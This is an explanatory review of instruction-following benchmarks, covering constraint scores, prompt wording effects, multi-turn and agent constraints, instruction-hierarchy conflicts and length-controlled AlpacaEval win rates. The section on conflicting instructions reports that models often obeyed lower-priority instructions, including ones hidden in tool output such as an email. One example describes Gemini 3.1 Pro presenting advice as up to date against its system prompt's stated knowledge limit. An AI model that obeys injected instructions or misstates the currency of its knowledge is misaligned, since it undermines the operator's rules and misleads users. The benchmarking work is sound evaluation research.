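The best IFBench score has risen less than you might expect from the early results for GPT-4.1 and Claude. When the benchmark appeared, OpenAI's o3 already did better than the models Pyatkin and colleagues trained to follow constraints, some of which scored about 54%. Grok 4.3 now has the highest score that Artificial Analysis lists, at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both at 82.9%. The benchmark has only 300 prompts, so these three models are effectively tied. The best score has hardly changed since May, when Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%.

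The scores that Ai2 published in May show more of the field:

| Developer | Models | IFBench score |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.20, Grok 4.3 | 82.9%, 81.3% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Pro | 78.0%, 77.2%, 77.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | 75.9%, 73.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 54.3% to 58.6% |

A model's developer predicts its score here much better than its size does. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, did as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the three Claude models scored within five points of one another. If the scores mainly reflected general ability, larger models should have clearly outscored smaller ones from the same developer. This suggests that the developer's post-training matters more, including how it teaches a model to weigh constraints against the rest of the request.

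Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis similarly told Ai2 that instruction following of this kind rarely improves as a by-product of training on coding or tool use. Targeted training can raise the score, as it did for Amazon's *Rufus-Air*.

None of this shows whether the leading models have become better at following constraints in general. Ai2 has published its training constraints, prompts and code, and a developer who used them would be teaching a fairly broad skill. But IFBench's own 58 constraint types and their verifiers are public too. A developer could generate any number of practice prompts from them without copying any test prompts, as others did with IFEval. Readers couldn't tell from the score which kind of training the developer had used.

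New constraints could show whether a model's gains on IFBench are general, if researchers control for difficulty. Suppose a model released before IFBench scores 45% on both IFBench and a new set. The two sets are then about equally hard for a model that has practised neither. If a 2026 model scores 83% on IFBench but 60% on the new set, the 23-point gap is a reasonable estimate of how much practice on IFBench-like constraints raised its IFBench score. If it scores 83% on both, the improvement is general. Several older models would make a better control than one, since any single model may have unusual strengths.

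### Ten related prompts instead of one

Dong and colleagues kept IFEval's types of constraint and varied the prompts. Their benchmark, IFEval++, has ten related prompts for each of IFEval's 541 items: the original and nine variants written by a language model. One original asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. The variants come in three kinds, with three of each per item:

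- A rephrased prompt makes the same demands in different words.
- A prompt with a distractor adds a compatible condition, such as a blank line between paragraphs, which the verifier ignores.
- A reconfigured prompt changes the constraint or the task slightly, for instance to a post of around 450 words.

Only the rephrased prompts test the effect of wording by itself. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to remove faulty variants, giving it each prompt along with the verifier's code. In a trial with 3,000 deliberately faulty prompts, it caught 2,997.

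A model gets credit for an item only if it passes all ten prompts. If $x_{ij}$ is prompt $j$ for item $i$, and $r_{ij}$ is the model's response to it, then over $N$ items

$$\text{reliable@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{k}\text{pass}(x_{ij},r_{ij}).$$

With $k=1$, this is ordinary prompt-level accuracy on IFEval. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models with $k=10$, and GPT-5 did best. Its score fell from 95.9% on IFEval to 78.4% on IFEval++, a relative drop of 18.3%. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, had the largest relative drop, at 61.8%.

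Any imperfect model will score lower when it has to pass ten times instead of once, so these drops are less alarming than they look. If a model passes each prompt with probability $p$, and its failures are independent, it passes all ten with probability $p^{10}$. For GPT-5 that is $0.959^{10}$, or about 66%. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for other models.

| Model | Original prompt | All ten prompts | All ten, if failures were independent |
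|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 0.4% |

All four models did better than they would have if failures were independent, because a model tends to fail several versions of the same difficult item and pass every version of an easy one. The 18.3% drop doesn't mean that GPT-5 fails 18% of reworded prompts. With independent failures, a model that passed 97.6% of individual prompts would score 78.4% on this measure. A larger $k$ would have produced a larger drop for the same model.

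Dong and colleagues offer better evidence that changing the prompt matters. They also ran four models ten times on each original prompt, with some randomness in the responses. Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten repeats on 85.6% of items, but passed all ten related prompts on 71.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 53.0% and 34.8%. A model had to pass ten times in both cases, so that requirement can't explain the difference.

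Rewording accounts for little of the drop in scores, at least for the stronger models. Llama passed the original and all three rephrased versions on 88.9% of items, about three points below its score on the originals alone. It passed 80.0% when the three variants were distractor prompts and 80.6% when they were reconfigured prompts. GPT-5 scored 90.4% with rephrased prompts, 86.5% with distractors and 88.7% with reconfigured prompts. Some of the extra failures are understandable, since "around 450 words" is a harder target than "at least 400". But in a pilot with Qwen3-8B, changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" caused failures on many prompts, even though the new limit is slightly looser.

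The losses also depend heavily on the type of constraint. Averaged over six models, the gap between accuracy and reliable@10 was 3.1 points for adding a title and 41.0 points for writing entirely in capitals.

Developers could train for this measure as well. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on further variants of IFEval's prompts, after removing exact duplicates of the test prompts, and its reliable@10 rose from 34.8% to more than 45%. Fine-tuning on general instructions lowered it slightly. They take this as a sign that training on closely related examples improves reliability. A high IFEval++ score could therefore be ambiguous in the same way as a high IFEval score.

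### The same word count in different words

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, isolated the effect of wording more strictly. They used 100 short factual tasks, such as naming the largest planet, and required an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They changed only the sentence that stated the required length, keeping the task, the number and the verifier the same. Thirteen models answered each version three times. The table gives the average for eleven of them.

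| Wording | Correct word count |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

The averages hide large differences between models. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 54.7% with the plain wording to 4.7% with the worst wording in this table, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell only from 82.3% to 79.0%.

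The double negative at the top of the table did no harm, so negation alone doesn't seem to explain the lower scores. A further experiment with nine of the models supports this. The plain wording scored 54.9%, while "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" scored only 36.7%, even though it contains no negative. The bad "avoid" wording scored only slightly lower, at 33.8%. The 36.7% score seems the most worrying result in the study, because a user could easily write that sentence.

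Changing the wording also changed how the models ranked. With "Use no word count except N", the average score fell to 18.7%, and 24.1% of model pairs reversed order relative to the plain wording. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first to fifth, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved into first.

Some pairs of models would have swapped order even if the wording had stayed the same. When Zhan and colleagues ran the plain wording twice, 5 of the 55 pairs, or about 9%, changed order between runs. The 24.1% is well above that level, but the least disruptive of their other wordings reversed 7.4% of pairs, which is no more than a rerun would produce.

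Five people judged whether six of the wordings required exactly N words. They agreed unanimously about the plain wording and about "Your answer should have no length other than N words", and agreement was at least 90% for each of the other four. Yet models scored 12.2 points lower on the "no length other than" wording than on the plain one. Although people understood these sentences, few would tell a chatbot to "use no word count except eight", so a score on such a sentence is closer to a stress test than a forecast of everyday performance.

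The very short answers also limit what the study can show about ordinary prompts. One extra word makes a five-word answer fail, and with the plain wording the models missed the target by only 0.71 words on average. When the researchers accepted anything from 8 to 12 words, six models scored 89.4% with the plain wording and 80.6% with an "avoid" version, a much smaller drop. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off, which probably made counting harder. The main results exclude two Gemini models, which wrote about three words whatever the target. The researchers couldn't rule out a fault in how their software saved those responses.

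Wording affected scores on other constraints too, but not always in the same direction. When a response had to include a keyword exactly once, "avoid" wording cut the average from 77.4% to 44.3%, mostly because models left the keyword out. When a response had to consist entirely of valid JSON, "avoid" wording raised the average from 13.1% to 20.6%. Nearly all the gain came from one older model, GPT-4o mini, which went from 7.0% to 55.0%. With the plain wording, it tended to wrap its JSON in formatting marks that the verifier rejected. DeepSeek Chat, the only model that did well with the plain wording, got worse with the "avoid" wording.

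These results are a bigger problem for benchmarks that state each constraint in one fixed sentence than for IFEval, which varies the phrasing from prompt to prompt. Varied phrasing makes the overall score less dependent on any single sentence, but measuring how much a model's success depends on phrasing still requires several versions of the same prompt.

### Instructions that go against training habits

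In post-training, models learn to write tidy answers with lists and correct spelling, as human annotators do. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can drop such habits on request. It contains 1,012 questions of eight kinds, half in English and half in Chinese. One question asks for ten tips on building a good physique without lists or separate paragraphs. Another poses ten easy questions and tells the model to get only five right. Others require code without comments, or a set number of typing errors in each sentence.

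Programs can't check many of these instructions, so judge models score them. The researchers chose a judge and a prompt for each kind of instruction, which raised the judges' agreement with human experts from 88% to 98%. They made those choices by comparing accuracy, so the 98% may be a little too high.

OpenAI's o3 did best on the English questions in *Inverse IFEval*, with 75.7%, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 34.4%. Some models that did well on IFEval did badly on this benchmark. For example, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which answers without reasoning first, ranked fifth on IFEval and fifteenth on *Inverse IFEval*. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

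The researchers attribute the low scores to "cognitive inertia" from supervised fine-tuning. They didn't compare models before and after that training, however, and the results for different kinds of instruction don't fit a single cause very well:

| Kind of instruction (English) | o3 | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3-235B without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write code without comments | 82.9% | 79.7% | 85.4% |
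| Avoid the usual formatting | 68.4% | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| Give some wrong answers on purpose | 78.9% | 58.4% | 21.9% |
| Notice a flawed question | 56.7% | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| All eight kinds | 75.7% | 54.2% | 40.3% |

Models have a strong habit of commenting code, yet all three usually left comments out when told to. If habit alone explained the results, the code scores should be lower. Answering five of ten questions wrongly takes some planning as well as breaking a habit, and reasoning helps a lot with that task.

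The flawed questions test whether a model points out a mistake without being told to look for one. In one, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to choose their total over 20 days from four options. The correct total, 1,520, isn't among them. The model should point this out, but one that picks the nearest option has arguably followed the instruction too closely. Reasoning made Qwen much worse at these questions, but it would be odd to count that as a failure to follow instructions.

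The researchers compare these questions to an IQ test, whose puzzles rarely come up in daily life but may still reveal a general ability. If the comparison is right, a model's score should depend on that ability and not on incidental features such as the language of the question. For some models, language matters a lot. The Chinese and English halves contain the same instructions in translation, and o3 scored almost the same on both, but Qwen3-235B with reasoning scored 70.6% in Chinese and 54.2% in English. On the questions that called for deliberate mistakes, it scored 94.6% in Chinese and 58.4% in English.

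## Do scores carry over to longer and more demanding tasks?

The average IFEval prompt is 37 words long, has about 1.5 constraints and arrives as a single message. Short prompts like these hardly test whether a model can follow instructions spread across several messages or resolve conflicts between them, which real use often requires. Suppose a school gives its teachers a chatbot whose system prompt forbids naming pupils. A teacher first asks it to keep every answer under 100 words, and later asks for an explanation of photosynthesis that includes the word "sunlight". The response then has to meet three conditions, only one of which is in the latest message. If the teacher goes on to ask for a named list of pupils who failed the quiz, the model also has to decide whether to follow the school's instruction or the teacher's.

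### How ComplexIF works

ComplexIF, which Xu and colleagues released in November 2026, tests several constraints spread over a conversation. It has 1,245 tasks that programs check and 1,471 that use rubrics. The researchers built the program-checked tasks as follows:

1. A language model took requests from three earlier benchmarks and removed their constraints, leaving only a topic.
2. The researchers drew one to three constraints at random from IFBench. They never combined six constraints that leave no room for others, such as answering with one of four options and nothing else.
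3. A language model playing the user planned a conversation of four to ten messages. Another step worked the first constraint into the opening message and any others into later ones.
4. A strong model, either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, played the assistant.
5. The strong model wrote up to eight versions of the final response. The researchers kept the task only if at least one version met every constraint.

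They then selected tasks to balance constraint types and conversation lengths. The model under test reads the whole conversation, including the strong model's earlier replies, and writes only the final response.

In one task, the user first asks for a poem in which an unquoted explanation follows every quoted phrase. In the third message, the user adds that the last word of each sentence must be the first word of the next. In the fourth, the user asks only for a more timeless and elegant revision, but both rules still apply. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the first rule but failed the task because it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light".

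For the rubric tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new conversations and criteria modelled on AdvancedIF's. Some of the conversations have a system prompt. One such prompt limits the model's knowledge of social media to early 2023 and tells it to say so when asked about later trends. Four messages later, the user asked which hashtags were popular in June 2024, and Gemini 3.1 Pro presented its advice as completely up to date.

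Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the program-checked tasks, passing 48.4%, while the average for the 14 models was 25.1%. Impossible prompts can't explain these low scores, because all but three tasks have a known passing response. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the rubric tasks, scoring 76.5% against 72.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That lead is harder to interpret, because the researchers kept only rubric tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved at least once.

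### What three constraints cost

On average, models passed 33.4% of the program-checked tasks with one constraint, 20.5% of those with two and 12.5% of those with three. The pass rate fell because each added constraint gave models another chance to fail, not because they got worse at individual constraints. They met 33.4% of the constraints in tasks with one, 40.1% in tasks with two and about 38% in tasks with three.

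Xu and colleagues remarked on how similar the relative loss was across models. With three constraints, 12 of the 14 models kept between 26% and 38% of their one-constraint pass rate, whether that rate was near 41% or near 16%. The other two, both Gemini models, kept about half.

This pattern is odd if constraints fail independently. A model that meets a single constraint with probability $q$ would meet three with probability $q^3$, so the share of its pass rate it keeps would be

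$$\frac{q^3}{q}=q^2.$$

Strong models should therefore keep much more than weak ones.

| Model | One constraint | Three constraints | Share kept | Share kept if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 31.6% | 53% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 15.3% | 38% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.2% | 11.2% | 37% | 9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 4.2% | 26% | 3% |

All four models did better than they would if failures were independent, and the weakest exceeded its predicted score by the largest factor. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the clustering of failures on the hardest items, which also occurs on IFEval++. In a subset of 1,168 tasks, 36% of the tasks were solved by no model and 4% by every model.

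The filter probably also contributes. Suppose the strong model meets easy constraints 80% of the time and hard ones 20% of the time. In eight attempts, it has an 83% chance of solving a task with one hard constraint at least once, so most such tasks pass the filter. Its chance is only 6% for a task with three hard constraints, even if the constraints fail independently. It will almost always solve a task with three easy constraints. The remaining three-constraint tasks will therefore have easier constraints than the remaining one-constraint tasks, and easy constraints will tend to appear together.

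The results for Qwen3 32B fit this account. It met 16.4% of constraints in one-constraint tasks but 26.5% in three-constraint tasks, although adding constraints should not make each one easier. If it met each constraint independently, it would pass about one of the 215 three-constraint tasks at the lower rate and about four at the higher rate. It actually passed nine. For Claude Opus 4.6, the two rates are almost the same (40.7% and 42.3%), so a change in average difficulty explains little of why it passed more three-constraint tasks than independence would predict.

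The "about a third" figure therefore applies to this set of tasks and shouldn't be used to predict the loss from a third constraint elsewhere. Without the filter, the loss would probably be larger, but some of the tasks might be impossible. A cleaner test would also give the model the constraints from each three-constraint task one at a time, in the same conversation, so that they would be equally hard in both conditions.

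Failures compound in the same way on rubric tasks, though success rates are higher. Models met 90.6% of individual criteria, but their pass rate fell from 75.7% on tasks with one to three criteria to 28.3% on tasks with 15 to 20, though only 24 tasks had that many.

### Reasoning and the choice of judge

Reasoning before answering helped more than using a larger model. It raised Qwen3.5 9B's score from 16.0% to 28.0% on the program-checked tasks and gave the 27B version a similar gain, whereas going from 4B to 27B without reasoning added only about seven points. GPT-OSS 120B scored 12.7% at low reasoning effort and 23.1% at high effort. This makes sense, because planning and checking help a model meet several constraints at once. Reasoning also made the Qwen models' responses much longer, from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000.

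This affects the main ranking, in which the Claude and Gemini models reasoned and most of the open models didn't. With reasoning, Qwen3.5 27B scored 37.6%, above Claude Opus 4.6 at 31.5% and about level with Gemini 3.5 Flash at 36.2%. A developer choosing between these models might use different settings from those in the ranking.

On the rubric tasks, the same responses from all 14 models averaged 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. The three judges ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97, so Xu and colleagues recommend relying on the ranking more than on the scores.

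GPT-OSS 120B showed no clear sign of favouring its own responses, but the results leave some doubt about Claude Opus 4.6. It scored itself and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about eight points higher than the other two judges did on average. It scored the two Gemini models, which were about as strong, only about five points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 still came first under each of the other judges, though its lead was only 1.6 points under GPT-5.5.

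### Do models forget earlier constraints?

In ComplexIF, longer conversations weren't measurably harder. The pass rate changed by +0.53 percentage points per additional user message (standard error 0.46), so a loss of more than about two points between four and ten messages is unlikely. Models also met constraints from the opening message as often as those given just before the final response. Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from satisfying constraints together rather than from losing track of them.

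The program-checked tasks all have conversations of at least four messages, so they can't show whether going from one message to four lowers scores. There is some reason to suspect it does, because Xu and colleagues also ran seven open models on IFBench, and all seven scored lower on ComplexIF's one-constraint tasks than on IFBench. Gemma 4 31B, for example, scored 51.0% on IFBench and 38.6% on those tasks, even though some IFBench prompts have two constraints. The two benchmarks also differ in topics and in their mix of constraints, so the longer conversations may not be the cause.

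*SEQUOR* tested conversations of 50 turns and reached a different conclusion. It took constraints such as "Don't use any pronouns" from real chats and removed those that models satisfy by default or that judges couldn't agree on. A model then answered 50 generated questions that a particular person might ask over a day. A judge, GPT-OSS 120B, checked every response against every constraint still in force. The table gives the change in accuracy between the first and last turns, in percentage points.

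| Model | One constraint | Three from the start | One, replaced every ten turns | One, rising to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −10.5 | −24.4 | −11.5 | −40.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | −4.5 | −16.5 | −9.3 | −40.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −35.5 | −41.5 | −45.5 | −59.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −54.5 | −62.0 | −44.5 | −93.5 |
| Average of 11 models | −26.1 | −37.5 | −22.7 | −65.4 |

The last column exaggerates the effect of time, because it compares a turn with one constraint to a turn with three. The first column is the clearest evidence of decline, since the number of constraints never changes. But constraints do seem harder to follow when they are added over several turns than when they are given together. After the third constraint was added, average accuracy was lower than in conversations that started with all three.

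Conversation length can't be the whole explanation, although Xu and colleagues suggest that much longer conversations may behave differently from theirs. When SEQUOR replaced the constraint every ten turns, accuracy returned to its initial level with each replacement and then fell again. By turn 50, the current constraint was only nine turns old, and ComplexIF found no loss over that many turns.

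The earlier replies may matter more. In ComplexIF, a strong model wrote them, and in the poem task they follow the rules, giving the tested model an example to copy. In SEQUOR, each model sees its own replies, so it can copy an earlier lapse. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. It put a formatting rule in the system message and scored the model's response to a second user message. Models averaged 79.6% when the first exchange was compatible with the rule, but 68.9% or 59.5% when parts of that exchange went against it.

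ComplexIF's filter could also hide a decline. If long conversations made constraints harder to meet, the strong model would fail more of the long tasks, and the researchers would discard the ones it failed. They then balanced the set to have the same number of tasks at each length, so the final counts would not show that fewer long tasks had survived. SEQUOR also filtered its constraints, but tested them outside the conversations.

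SEQUOR also has weaknesses. When a conversation exceeded a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest text, which could include a constraint from the first turn. That may explain some of the losses for GPT-OSS 120B, whose single-constraint conversations averaged 95,000 tokens. Dropped text can't explain the losses when constraints changed regularly. The judge also wrongly failed 11.5% of compliant responses in a test on single messages, and nobody knows whether that rate rises over a conversation. Most of the models tested were small or from 2025. To settle the disagreement, researchers could run SEQUOR's conversations twice, once with the model's own replies and once with compliant replies from another model.

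### Up to 20 constraints in one prompt

MOSAIC, the business-writing benchmark by Purpura and colleagues, leaves out the conversation and varies only the list of constraints. Each of its 4,000 prompts has one to 20 constraints from a pool of 21. Qwen3 8B met the largest share of constraints when there were no more than about six. Results fluctuated with seven to 15 constraints, and nearly every model did worse with more than 15. Because the score is the share of constraints met, this drop means that models got worse at individual constraints, which goes beyond the compounding in ComplexIF.

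Some constraints may be incompatible. MOSAIC has no filter like ComplexIF's, and a prompt with 20 constraints includes nearly the whole pool. One constraint requires a special marker at the start of the content, and another requires the response to be in JSON. Qwen3 8B's compliance with these two had a correlation of −0.53, so it tended to follow one or the other. Most models also had difficulty combining required keywords with simple, readable language. Such conflicts can push the joint pass rate below what independence predicts, the opposite of the ComplexIF result.

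A constraint's position in the list also affected how reliably models followed it. The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models did better with constraints near the top, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better with later ones. Compliance for Claude and Gemini rose sharply at position 19 and fell just as sharply at position 20. Purpura and colleagues wonder whether the models' architecture is responsible, but they can't check this for the closed models.

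I would be cautious about the top-of-list effect.

The average for position 1 includes every prompt, but the average for position 19 includes only prompts with at least 19 constraints, which are harder for other reasons. A model that followed constraints equally well at every position would still appear to do worse near the end of the list. The higher scores of Gemini and Claude late in the list are more convincing, because this bias would lower them. Position 20 occurs in only about 200 prompts, so the abrupt fall there could partly be noise.

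### The instructions that agents receive

An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, usually works under a long system prompt. For *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected the system prompts of 50 real agents, including the coding agent Cursor. GPT-4o drafted user requests for them, and people rewrote the drafts. The resulting 707 instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, and the longest has 15,630 words.

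The best model followed 27.2% of the instructions perfectly. GPT-4o met 58.5% of the individual constraints, compared with 87.0% on IFEval. Assuming that a model meets each constraint independently would give a poor estimate here too. o1-mini met 59.8% of constraints, the highest rate in the study. At that rate, it would satisfy 12 independent constraints about 0.2% of the time, but it followed 26.9% of instructions perfectly, partly because some instructions have far fewer constraints than average.

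Two kinds of constraint caused particular trouble:

- Conditional constraints apply only in some cases, such as a keyword that the model must include if its output exceeds 100 words. Models met about 24% to 42% of these. When the researchers removed the condition and made the constraint always apply, models succeeded on more than 30% of the ones they had failed, which suggests that they had misjudged whether the condition held.
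- Tool constraints say which tools an agent may use and how. Models met about 40% to 46% of them. Most errors involved using a forbidden tool or omitting a required one.

IFEval and IFBench include almost nothing like either kind of rule, so a high score on them is little evidence of how well an agent handles such rules.

Almost no model perfectly followed any instruction longer than 6,000 words. Qi and colleagues recommend splitting such instructions into smaller tasks. But long instructions also tend to contain more constraints, so the result doesn't show that length alone is the problem.

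All these models date from early 2025 or before, and *AGENTIF* has no directly comparable results for the latest ones. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), which reviews this research, still cites the original figure of under 30%. A related benchmark, *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026), gives some idea of progress. It scores complete agents on everyday tasks, and the best of four commercial agents, Manus, scored 0.645 out of 1 in tests set up in December 2025. By August, *OneDayAgent* (2026) reported 0.821 for its own system. These scores also cover factual accuracy and logic, so they are not comparable with the 27.2%.

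Newer tests also vary where an instruction appears. *Harness-IF* (2026) puts rules for coding agents in places such as the system prompt, tool descriptions, project files and the user's message. Different people write these texts, and their rules can conflict.

### When instructions conflict

IHEval tests whether models give priority to the system message, then the user's message, then the conversation history, and then tool output. In one task, the system message tells the model to extract the verbs from whatever the user writes, so when the user asks for a translation into Spanish, the model should list the verbs instead of translating.

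Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of each task. The reference version puts all the instructions in one user message. The aligned version splits them across sources without conflict, and the conflict version adds a contradictory instruction with lower priority. Programs score all the responses.

| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9% | 91.0% | 70.0% |
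| Qwen2 72B | 87.6% | 85.7% | 47.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9% | 85.1% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3% | 78.8% | 14.0% |

Llama had the highest reference score in the table and the lowest score under conflict, so ordinary instruction-following scores would have been misleading here. In 87% of the failures on tasks built from IFEval's formatting rules, the model obeyed only the lower-priority instruction. Stating the priority order explicitly in the system message barely helped, raising Llama's score only to 17.1%. The models often responded to tone instead, following the system message more when its wording was strict and less when the conflicting instruction was worded strictly.

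How much these scores matter depends on whether one accepts the priority order. The order suits a business that needs its rules to hold no matter what customers type, and OpenAI's Model Spec uses a similar one. But IHEval also marks down a model for asking which instruction to follow, even though some users would prefer that question to a list of verbs they didn't ask for.

Later models can do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, and overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Some conflicts are indirect, as when the system prompt forbids the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". Configurations averaged 84.6% when a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, but only 69.6% when the conflicting instruction was hidden in a tool's output, such as an email the user had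 asked the model to summarise. Configurations that scored well on the first kind of conflict did not always score well on the second. Several models refused unauthorised actions more reliably than they ignored hidden instructions to change the language or facts of a response, so a test of harmful actions alone would have missed many failures.

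## Do length and formatting raise scores without better answers?

A model's win rate can rise just because its responses got longer, even if they didn't get better. Dubois and colleagues tested how much length could affect win rates on AlpacaEval by changing only the prompt given to GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate against its own ordinary responses was 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

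Some of that 41-point difference may be deserved, since a detailed answer can be more useful. But people use leaderboards to compare models, and one extra sentence in the prompt changed the order. Claude 2.1 normally scored 15.7%, below Mixtral 8x7B at 18.3%. With the request for detail, it scored 24.4%.

### How length control works

Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate the win rate a model would have if its responses were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to the result. The regression adds up three terms and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function, $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$. A total of zero gives 50%, and larger totals give higher probabilities. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the model's response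 is

$$q_x=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh(d_x)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

The model term is the difference in overall strength between the two models. In the length term, $d_x$ is the difference in length between the two responses, divided by the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the length effect. Because $\tanh$ levels off at 1, making a long response even longer has less and less effect. The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than others. For example, a model might do worse than usual on coding prompts because the baseline is especially good at coding.

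After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all $N$ instructions:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{x}\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big).$$

Suppose two models are equally good at everything, so the model and instruction terms are both zero. The length coefficient is 0.6, and one model's responses are always longer by one standard deviation. The length term is then $0.6\times\tanh(1)\approx 0.46$, which gives the wordier model a win rate of $\sigma(0.46)\approx 61\%$. Setting the length term to zero lowers the win rate to $\sigma(0)=50\%$, as it should for equal models. Doubling the difference in length would raise the original win rate only to 64%, and no difference could raise it above 65%.

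The researchers estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, from all the models together, and fit the other coefficients separately for each model. Adding a model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the other models' scores.

### What changed on AlpacaEval

Each cell of the table gives the raw win rate, followed by the length-controlled one.

| Model | Concise prompt | Ordinary prompt | Detailed prompt |
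|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 15.8% | 9.2% → 19.3% | 12.8% → 22.0% |

The adjustment worked very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral but less well for the others. Claude 2.1 could still gain or lose several points depending on the prompt, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's range widened slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.2. Relative to the average score, the spread across the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%, because the adjusted win rates are also higher.

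Length control also changed the rankings of models running with their ordinary prompts. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote fairly short responses, rose 20 places. A version of Mistral that Snorkel had trained on preferences, whose responses were more than twice as long, dropped eight places. Dubois and colleagues think that developers of open models may have been exploiting the judge's preference for longer responses, intentionally or not.

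The evidence that length control brings AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's is weak. The rise in correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 has a p-value of 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the rise is real, it suggests the judge rewarded length more than Arena's voters did. It can't show that length control removed all the length bias, because the voters may favour long responses too.

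### When length is hard to separate from quality

The invented example assumed that we knew the length coefficient. In practice the regression has to estimate it from the model's own results, which requires responses of different lengths. Suppose a model's responses are so consistently long that $\tanh(d_x)$ is close to 1 on every prompt, and that its raw win rate is 65%. Two explanations fit these results equally well:

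- The models are equally good and the length coefficient is 0.6, so the adjusted win rate should be 50%.
- The model is better by 0.6 and length has no effect, so the adjusted win rate should stay at 65%.

Adding more prompts would settle the matter only if some of the responses were shorter. Dubois and colleagues raise a similar objection to a rival method, which averages a model's win rate on prompts where it wrote the longer response with its win rate on prompts where it wrote the shorter one. If a model wrote the shorter response on only ten of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, those ten would determine half its score. The regression uses the data more efficiently, but it can't make up for a lack of variation in length.

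A developer could also exploit the adjustment by making bad responses short. To test this, the researchers cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, which seems fair because most of the answers were now useless. But because the short responses lost and the long ones won, the regression attributed the losses to length and produced an adjusted win rate of 25.9%. The researchers then added a small penalty on large length coefficients, so that the regression would attribute poor results to the model first. This reduced the adjusted win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

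A more basic objection is that longer responses often contain more content. The kitchen explanation of photosynthesis is 84 words longer than the textbook one, and a child would probably enjoy it because of the content those words add. If a model's longer responses win mainly because they include more useful examples, its length coefficient will be high for a good reason, and removing the length term will take away deserved credit. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes you want to compare responses as if they were equally long. In their experiment, GPT-4 Turbo's adjusted win rate with the concise prompt was still only 41.9%. The judge may have had some remaining bias, or the concise responses may have left out things people want.

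The regression also uses the same length coefficient for all of a model's prompts, from a request for a detailed travel plan, where extra length may help, to a request for an answer in under 100 words, where extra length breaks the instruction.

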